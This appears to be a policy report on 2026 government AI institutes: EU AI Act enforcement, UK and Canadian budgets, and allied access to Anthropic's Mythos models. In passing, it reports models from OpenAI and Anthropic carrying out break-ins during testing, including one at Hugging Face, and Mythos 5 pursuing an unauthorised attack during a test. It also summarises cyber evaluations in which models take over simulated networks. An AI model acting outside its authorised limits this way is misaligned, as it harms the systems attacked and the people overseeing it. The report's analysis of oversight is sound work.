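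On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. An institute that relies on voluntary access could not have sent such requests.

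By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected the investigations to begin that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU. Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

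Some Europeans worried that dramatic incidents would take up too much of the AI Office's time. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She wanted the Commission to check whether developers had also considered fundamental rights and effects on society. The AI Office must by law cover these subjects, but because its staff is small, its priorities in practice could end up close to those of the British and American institutes.

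### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The companies have a possible defence. Several lawyers argued in October that the AI Act did not cover the two break-ins because both happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service (quoted in a study of internal use by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

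The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Article 55 partly supports them, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But the duty applies to developers of models that the Act covers, so the developer of a model still outside the Act can argue that the duty has not yet begun.

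Much therefore depends on when a model counts as being on the market or in service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) generally treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal uses that neither support a product for others nor affect people's rights, but not for models with systemic risk. On this reading, a frontier model could fall under the Act once its developer starts using it internally, even if no customer ever does.

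Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the law exempts models they don't release. She points out that, by OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. That makes OpenAI's case hard for the Commission. The exemption seems to apply if the company was only testing the model, but the Commission can argue that the model was in service if staff were already relying on it for their work. Developers increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a single model may be both a research subject and a working tool.

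If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the AI Office can compel access to a model once it is on the market, but before then it may have to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, as the other institutes do.

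## Budget and staffing records before and after 2025

AI institutes need money and specialists whether they examine models under a law or by agreement with developers. If the US reversal had made allied governments lose interest in their institutes, budgets should have fallen after February 2025. If staying close to Washington protected an institute, the British institute should have done best.

The figures fit neither expectation well. Britain planned a modest cut to its institute's budget for 2026–27, then announced a much larger increase in October 2026. Canada only added money. In the table, "planned" marks a figure from a budget or an announcement rather than a spending record, and "not researched" means the government may or may not have published the figure.

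| Body | Money per year before February 2025 | Latest money | Staff before February 2025 | Latest staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Gap: no separate figure for 2024–25 | £60m for 2026–27 (planned), plus £120m over an unstated period (planned) | Gap | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) |
| Canadian institute | C$10m on average (planned) | C$10m on average (planned), plus C$50m over an unstated period (planned) | Gap | Gap |
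| Japanese institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched; the government has promised many more |
| South Korean institute | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| EU AI Office | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | About 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety |
| US CAISI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

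Only the British and Canadian rows include funding figures. The British annual figure is six times the Canadian one before currency conversion, and converting widens the gap because a pound is worth more than a Canadian dollar. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg called the UK institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. That would put it ahead of US CAISI, though the ranking does not show by how much.

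### The Canadian calculation

Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*. That averages C$10 million a year, though the government may have planned to spend less in the first years, while the institute was starting its research programmes, and more later.

The AI strategy of June 2026 added another C$50 million, doubling the government's total commitment to C$100 million. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* and the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, both reported the sum without the period it covers, so the institute's new annual budget is not yet clear. The new money would double the average annual budget to C$20 million if spread over five years or, if spread over two, raise it to C$35 million while the money lasted.

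### Britain's cut and its reversal

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes a figure for it several times a year. The British financial year runs from April to March.

- In April 2025, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025–26.
- In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in all. The Treasury had agreed the total in June.
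- In its revised budget for 2025–26, DSIT raised that year's figure to £69 million.
- In May 2026, DSIT (2026) kept to £60 million for 2026–27, which was £9 million or 13% less than the revised budget for the year before.
- In October 2026, the government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The 13% figure slightly overstates the cut, because £3 million of the difference was money DSIT had added during the year. Compared with the original plan, the budget fell by £6 million, or 9%. But a budget that stays at £60 million for four years loses value each year through inflation.

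The AI institute's budget is one of only two lines, out of nine, in DSIT's October 2025 research plan that end the decade below their 2025–26 level. The other is Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, which DSIT expected to fall as a temporary guarantee scheme closed and a correction mechanism reduced the British payment. DSIT said only that the institute's money was meant to "maintain current operations" and, in May 2026, that the decrease was "in line with the Spending Review settlement". It did not explain how the institute would keep up the same work with less money. The first year may have included one-off costs, but this is a guess.

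All these figures are budgets. DSIT warned that its spending might not match its plans and that it might move money between programmes. The October 2026 money could also reach the institute before the financial year ends, in which case the planned cut may never take effect.

The new £120 million is five times the cut in the 2025 settlement, which gave the institute £24 million less than the £264 million it would have received from four more years at £66 million. The Treasury's announcement gave no period for the new money, so its effect on the annual budget is unclear. If the institute received all of it in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million. Spread over the three financial years after 2026–27, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports the same £120 million in the Budget that the chancellor, John Healey, presented four days after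 the announcement, so it should not be counted twice.

### The missing British baseline

DSIT has no figure for the British institute for 2024–25, the most important financial year for a before-and-after comparison because it was the last in which the institute had "safety" in its name for most of the year. In its revised budget for 2025–26, DSIT recorded a 100% increase on the year before and explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", so it had no earlier research spending to report.

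The institute was already well over a year old in April 2025, so DSIT probably meant that it first had its own line in the research budget that month and that its earlier costs were recorded under another heading. If so, the 100% increase results from how the costs were recorded.

In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for the institute to give out in grants for research on what the government called systemic safety, in a scheme to be run with two public research funders. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the first £4 million was to pay for about 20 projects. But grants are only part of an institute's costs. The separate British record begins on 1 April 2025, less than seven weeks after the government changed the institute's name, so it covers the budget only under the new name.

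### Differences in what governments count

Grants make the institutes' staffing hard to compare. The Canadian institute runs its research through other bodies, so a count of its own employees would miss most of the people doing the work. The UK institute employs many researchers directly and also gives grants. After it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute put its grant funding at more than £15 million in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025.

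Some of the grant money comes from outside the institute, such as OpenAI's share of the £27 million for the Alignment Project. Adding the whole £27 million to the institute's budget would count a developer's money as British public spending, and would probably count some of the institute's own money twice.

Testing a frontier model can take a lot of computing power, but spending on it is even harder to compare because governments often fund it through separate programmes. DSIT (2026) reported in its accounts for 2025–26 that the government had committed £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The institute's £60 million does not include this money. Canada also has a separate fund to help organisations pay for computing. The June 2026 strategy gave this fund C$700 million, 14 times what it gave the institute.

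Developers can also provide help that never appears in a public budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is investing £100 million in the lab. These credits are not for the AI institute, but they suggest that government spending may be a poor measure of the resources of a public body that works with AI companies.

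Salaries and staff numbers are also hard to compare. DSIT's budget tables give one figure for the UK institute, without dividing it between salaries, grants and other costs. The department's count of more than 100 people covers only technical staff, while the EU AI Office's 140 include the people who enforce the AI Act. The EU office's team for work comparable to the UK institute's has about 40 people, so it is probably smaller than the institute, even though the office's total is higher. Even the counts of 40 and 100 are not closely comparable, because the EU's AI safety specialists may include policy experts and the UK's technical staff may include people who build software.

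Japan's institute would be hard to place in the table even with complete records, because its members come from several public bodies and some may be on other payrolls.

### The reasons governments gave for spending

The British government gave somewhat different reasons in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 DSIT described the £66 million as "continued investment" in scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Two months later, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) named security, health and the economy as the priorities for public money. The renamed AI institute seemed well placed to benefit from the priority given to security.

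The institute's new name may have protected it from a larger cut, but nothing in the spending settlement shows that it did. The Treasury gave the intelligence agencies a rise of £600 million above inflation over the period, while the institute received a flat budget below its current one. Its £240 million came from a £2 billion package for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI programme, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same package included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, more than twice the institute's share.

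By October 2026, ministers were talking more about danger and dependence. HM Treasury said the extra £120 million would keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, by testing new systems and developing technical standards. It also said the wider package would reduce the country's dependence on others. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," though he was speaking mainly about chips and British AI companies. The institute's work still depended on access to models built overseas, and the money could not guarantee that access.

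The security incidents of that summer were another likely motive. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* placed the announcement in the context of growing alarm about OpenAI and Anthropic models that had caused incidents during testing. The Budget supports this reading, because it also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems acting outside their controls. Koopman reported that Healey presented AI in his Budget speech as the clearest case for government action.

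Canada's main reason for the funding was still public trust, as in the 2025 briefing note. According to Digital Watch, the government justified the additional money in 2026 by arguing that people, businesses and public institutions needed clearer ways to tell which AI systems were safe, especially as they began to use AI agents.

*Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that, according to the Canadian strategy, half of Canadians surveyed saw AI as a threat to humanity and only 12% of businesses had recently used it to produce goods or services. The government wanted to raise business use to 60% by 2034, so it was paying for safety research partly to make people more willing to use AI.

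The Japanese and European governments had more practical reasons, since both thought they had too little capacity to evaluate models. Of these governments, only Japan's cited the American institute as a reason to strengthen its own.

### Did closeness to Washington pay?

Britain, the government that had stayed closest to Washington, made the only documented cut. It agreed the lower budget in June 2025, four months after it had refused to sign the Paris declaration and removed "safety" from its institute's name. American policy might have contributed, since ministers had less diplomatic reason to spend generously on a subject that the White House had dismissed. But Britain is unlikely to have wanted to abandon the subject, because it promised the institute £240 million over four years. A simpler explanation for the 9% reduction is that the finance ministry was looking for savings, although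 the department's overall research budget was growing.

The British increase came when relations with Washington were strained. In September 2026, as Stan reported, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the United States had tested them. Healey announced the £120 million a month later. Canada, which was looking for partners other than the United States, had doubled its commitment in June. These cases suggest that an institute could get more money from its own government without good relations with Washington.

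Only two countries have usable figures, and Canada's institute started from a much smaller base, so the evidence is too thin to conclude that hedging brings larger budgets. By 2026 the White House was also promoting government tests of frontier models again, so a government that paid for more testing was moving in the same direction as Washington, whatever it said about dependence. The Canadian and British increases could therefore count as both hedging, because of the language around them, and alignment, because of the work they paid for.

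Growing fear of the models explains the timing of the British increase better than either strategy does, since the increase came after Anthropic had restricted Mythos and after the summer's break-ins. Fear explains the timing less well elsewhere. The Western Standard called the Canadian strategy "long-awaited", which suggests that ministers had started work on it before Mythos appeared. The Japanese government promised its institute more staff in December 2025, four months before Anthropic restricted the model.

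Budgets are better evidence of a government's priorities at home, because an institute competes for money with other programmes. The C$50 million for Canada's institute was about 2% of a C$2.3 billion strategy that mostly funded computing, business and skills. The British institute's £120 million was a larger share of its package, which Koopman put at more than £700 million. Among the security measures she lists, only the £165 million biosecurity programme received more. But the government also set up a new unit for rogue AI agents, a subject close to the institute's research on loss of control, instead of giving the institute the whole task. The institute's budget therefore covers only part of what Britain spends on the problem, and a future cut might mean only that ministers had moved some of the work elsewhere.

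A budget figure cannot show that foreign policy caused a funding decision. Healey could have announced the £120 million to make Britain a more useful partner for the Americans, to rely on them less, or to reassure voters after the break-ins. Treasury correspondence might help distinguish these motives, as might a case in which a government changed an institute's funding soon after an explicit American request.

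## Which institutes could test frontier models, and when

A larger budget lets an institute hire testers and buy computing power, but it does not oblige a developer to hand over a model. Between 2024 and August 2026, only the UK institute built a public record of testing American models before release. When many governments wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, the other allies mostly got it through cybersecurity agencies instead of their AI institutes.

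### Four kinds of access

Officials and journalists use the word "access" for several different things:

- Testing before release takes place while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.
- In a restricted release, the developer lets selected organisations use a model that the public cannot have, usually for a set purpose such as finding flaws in their own software.
- Anyone can use a public product, so an institute needs no special permission to test one. But the usual safeguards are in place, and criminals can get the model as soon as the institute can.
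- An institute that sees only company documents can check what a developer claims to do, but it cannot measure what the model does.

Institutes can do useful work with public products. In spring 2026 South Korea's science ministry planned simulated attacks using Claude Opus 4.7, so that it could share the weaknesses it found with Korean experts. Institutes can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without any agreements could therefore study dangerous abilities several months after they appeared in closed models.

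The public record of access has gaps, so an institute with no recorded access may still have had some. Developers publish safety reports called system cards with many of their models, but these list only some of the outside testers. The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined its restricted release of Mythos in June 2026, though a spokesperson said they included government bodies. The British government said in 2025 that it could not discuss its test results publicly.

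The table leaves out public products, which every institute could use.

| Institute | Special access on record, to August 2026 | Access through another agency |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Testing before release, since February 2024 at the latest | Not needed for Mythos |
| Canadian institute | OpenAI's documents, April 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security: Mythos, June 2026 |
| Japanese institute | None found, despite an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 | Japanese government: Mythos, June 2026 |
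| South Korean institute | None found, despite an agreement with Anthropic in June 2026 | Korea Internet & Security Agency: Mythos, June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Company documents | EU cybersecurity agency: Mythos 5, reported in September 2026 |

### Britain's tests and agreements

The British institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their work in November. They also tested OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The British institute did not announce the o1 test until 18 December, so the date of a published evaluation may be a poor guide to when the testers received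 the model.

All this happened under President Biden. The UK institute may have had trouble getting access at first, as Hemmadi reported, but by the end of 2024 two leading developers had let it test a model before launch.

The UK institute kept its access to frontier models after the US reversal. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work in which the UK institute and US CAISI attacked their safeguards to find weaknesses. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* called the access involved "deep system access". In November the UK institute published tests of whether three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. By July 2026 it was also testing the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. An outside body can learn things from such work that it could not learn from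 the model alone.

The government's agreements with the developers promise less than this record might suggest. For the institute, the February 2025 agreement with Anthropic meant only that existing research would continue. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, OpenAI's work with the government "may" include expanding its partnership with the institute and setting up a programme to share technical information.

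Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company promised the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the agreement's 36-month term. But the memorandum does not define "priority" or specify whether access would come before release, and like the OpenAI agreement, it is voluntary and has no legal force. Google DeepMind also committed to supporting the goals of the technology deal between Britain and the United States, linking its cooperation with Britain to good relations between the two governments.

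The institute's published results have not matched the strength of its wording about partnerships. It wrote in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* that the two had already worked together on testing for two years, but none of the entries in its list of posts is mainly about a test of a named Google model, while several are about Claude. The institute may have tested Google's models privately or included them in larger comparisons. It also began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

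### What the institute learned from Mythos Preview

The British evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best example of what an institute can do with early access. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

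The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to full takeover. The evaluators estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with the equipment itself.

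The evaluators concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Their simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. They also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

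A few weeks later these results were out of date. Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that later versions of one model can change the evaluators' estimates as much as a new release. An institute that had received Mythos Preview only once would have underestimated it.

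Small differences between models are less reliable. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed expert tasks 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the 73% the institute published in April, possibly because the tasks or the number of attempts differed.

Regular access also let the institute measure how quickly models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

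The institute called its April work "pre-deployment testing". The term doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic's first partners could use the model from 7 April, and it was never available to the public. The institute could examine the model's abilities directly while other allied governments were still asking for access.

### Washington's say in Project Glasswing

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which initially gave about 50 selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their software. In May the UK institute was the only body outside the United States with the model, according to Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The article also cited reports that the White House opposed giving more organisations access, and the Korean industry doubted that Anthropic could choose new countries by itself.

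On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It had first worked closely with the US government, existing partners and the security industry for several weeks, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the new members look after important infrastructure or widely used software. Anthropic said it would favour safety testers, among other groups, in later expansions. A government could reasonably choose its cybersecurity agency to take part instead of its AI institute, because the programme was mainly for repairing software, not assessing the model.

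### Canada: documents from OpenAI, a model from Anthropic

The Canadian institute's documented access resulted from a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the attacker had evaded the ban with a second account. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* that Solomon, the AI minister, then met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned that the company must "protect our children or the hammer comes down".

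Accounts differ on what the institute was supposed to examine. According to Karadeglija, the government said after the meeting that the institute would look at OpenAI's model. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* described a narrower task, in which Solomon would ask the institute to assess a report from OpenAI on its new systems for identifying "high-risk offenders" and people who repeatedly broke its rules. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report.

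These protocols seem to be the company's rules for spotting dangerous users and deciding what to do about them. Solomon did not mention an unreleased model, so this counts as access to documents. The protocols were probably the right thing to ask for, since even a thorough test of ChatGPT would not have revealed that the company had banned a user without calling the police. But the institute got them because a minister was angry after a disaster and had threatened regulation, so it could not count on the same cooperation with the next model.

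Solomon was also negotiating with Anthropic, and the Canadian institute was taking part in the talks. On 14 April Senator Carignan asked him whether Canada and its agencies would join Glasswing. Solomon replied that he had met Anthropic's leaders that morning and his staff had met the company the night before, but that he could not yet say (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Solomon also told the senators that he would not rely on companies to regulate themselves, and would use the institute's assessment of OpenAI to decide what rules were needed.

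Seven weeks later he confirmed to reporters that the government had joined, according to Global News. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* explained that the government used Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's electronic intelligence agency. The centre may have shared the model or its findings with the AI institute, but neither account mentions this.

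### Japan and South Korea

The Japanese government asked the United States to give Japan's three largest banks access to Mythos, and on 12 May officials from the banks met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in Tokyo. The American side said it would consider the request favourably, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The same day, Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would have the model within two weeks, she later said in Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

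On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among those newly given access to Anthropic's Mythos (Jiji Press). The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed "expanded access for like-minded nations", which suggests he saw access as a benefit of political friendship. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies on repairs, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Japan was also seeking advanced models from other developers, and OpenAI had indicated it would supply one.

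No public account lists Japan's AI institute among the recipients. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic did not get it into Glasswing in April, but it may have used the government's access for the frontier evaluations that the second Basic Plan assigned to it in July.

South Korea had wanted to gain access to Mythos through its AI institute. At the end of April Lee Haemin, a member of the National Assembly, complained that Britain had obtained Mythos through its institute while Korea had been left out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government would look into joining the project, with its institute at the centre of the effort. On 11 May his ministry made its case to Anthropic's head of global policy at a meeting that the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, also attended.

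Kim was not optimistic. He noted that Japan and Canada had agreements with Anthropic but still could not take part, and Korea had not yet signed one. Less than a month later, on 3 June, the ministry announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency and major Korean companies had secured access (Reuters). The minister had proposed a different agency.

The ministry and Anthropic set out the institute's role in the agreement they signed that month. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office, it said the two sides planned to evaluate how safely models behave in Korean. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* added that the tests would cover AI agents and that Korea had already arranged to cooperate with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing in Korean could reveal weaknesses that English-speaking evaluators would miss. Neither account mentions access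 to models before release.

### The American block on Mythos 5

The US government soon showed the new partners how easily it could intervene. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the expansion, Anthropic took its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney responded by calling reliance on a few American suppliers dangerous.

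Officials in Seoul were "assessing the situation", according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The directive covered the two new models, so the allies may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview. On 26 June the US Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). It is unclear which allied governments were among them.

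Anthropic's earlier agreements with the British and Japanese governments did not protect anyone from such an order, because a developer can keep its agreements only as far as its own government allows.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency gets Mythos 5

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing. The company had told the European Commission over the weekend. But ENISA did not get the model when the Canadians, Japanese and Koreans did. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed only on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it, about three months after selected partners first received it.

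ENISA, which is based in Greece, is a separate agency from the EU AI Office and does not enforce the AI Act's rules for developers. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EU officials could now examine the model independently instead of relying on Anthropic's own assessment, so the access went beyond permission to repair software. The EU was still joining a restricted release, because Anthropic's other partners had been using Mythos 5 since June.

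By then, the AI Office had had the legal power to evaluate models for five weeks, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a legal demand. The company may have become more willing once the Commission could compel it. But Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised ENISA access three months earlier, before the Commission had that power.

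The American block probably explains some of the delay, but the delay lasted another 11 weeks after Washington relaxed it. Anthropic and the Commission talked for months, and the terms of access may have contributed to the delay. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so American policy toward Europe is a weak explanation by itself.

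### Did the closest allies get access first?

The order in which governments received a Mythos model appears to match their closeness to Washington. Britain, which had stayed closest, came first. Canada, Japan and South Korea followed in June, and the EU, whose rules Vance had attacked in Paris, came last. The White House also influenced which governments got access, as Bessent's promise to Katayama showed, so being on bad terms with it put a government's access at risk.

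Closeness to the United States explains the middle of the list less well, since it should have put Japan far ahead of Canada. Japan had taken its case to the US Treasury Secretary, while Canada was openly looking for partners other than the United States. Yet both governments received Mythos on the same day. South Korea confirmed its access a day later.

Britain's lead also predates the US reversal, so staying close to Washington may have helped Britain keep that lead but cannot explain how it began. Its institute was testing unreleased models in early 2024, a year before the government renamed it, and had shared that work with the Americans under the Biden administration. By 2026 the institute had its own hacking simulations and years of results to compare with new ones, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to send it Mythos Preview.

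The British institute also received Mythos 5. In October 2026 it published an investigation of an unauthorised attack that the model had pursued during one of the institute's tests, though this does not show when the institute first had the model. By then its advantage had narrowed. In September Anthropic had reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which it had not done with its earlier models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). ENISA did not have that version either.

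## The autumn 2026 interruption of British access to American models

Anthropic's failure to send Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute was the first sign of a wider interruption. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the United States had tested them. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind.

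Britain had done more than any other allied government to stay close to Washington, and its institute had the most access to American models. The interruption is therefore the nearest thing to a test of whether staying close to Washington protects access, although other things changed in the same weeks.

### How Washington came to control foreign access

In June, a US government directive had already led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, which showed that the government could cut off foreign users. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department worried that people could get around the models' guardrails. The government later restored access, but the episode left a fear that the government could cut off access to the most advanced models without warning.

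On 7 July the House of Commons science committee pointed to the restrictions on Anthropic's models and to later limits on OpenAI's. It concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies important to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The White House's request became public 11 weeks later.

Later in July the American broadcaster CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the developers had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Both now needed the government to approve their lists of partners under a programme called Gold Eagle.

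CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said that participation was voluntary. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The June executive order allows, but does not require, a developer to choose its early partners together with the government. But the government had just blocked two of Anthropic's models, so the company had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

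### September: Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as AI minister, told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including one that the UK institute had reported. In his statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he used the institute's tests to show how quickly models were getting better at hacking. The government was relying on the institute to explain the danger to Parliament, and Anthropic had just released a model that the institute had not seen.

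Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 the week before. The company designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and offered it only to vetted users through two programmes, one developed with the US government. Jones reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to add other partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

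The institute did test another powerful American model that week, OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released it on 3 September and classed its hacking abilities as "critical", according to Jones. The US government was therefore not banning all British testing at the start of the month, unless OpenAI ignored a ban. The models' danger does not explain the difference well either, given Astra's rating.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Politico published its report two days later. The request had come from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

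A senior US official told Politico that the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, though neither company had confirmed this.

The official's claim about a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's record. The institute had tested several American models before release, and had tested Astra only three weeks earlier. American evaluators may have seen Astra first, in which case the policy was older than the British had realised or admitted. Otherwise, the official was presenting a new restriction as an old one.

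### October: what came back

The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without upsetting the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and said the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

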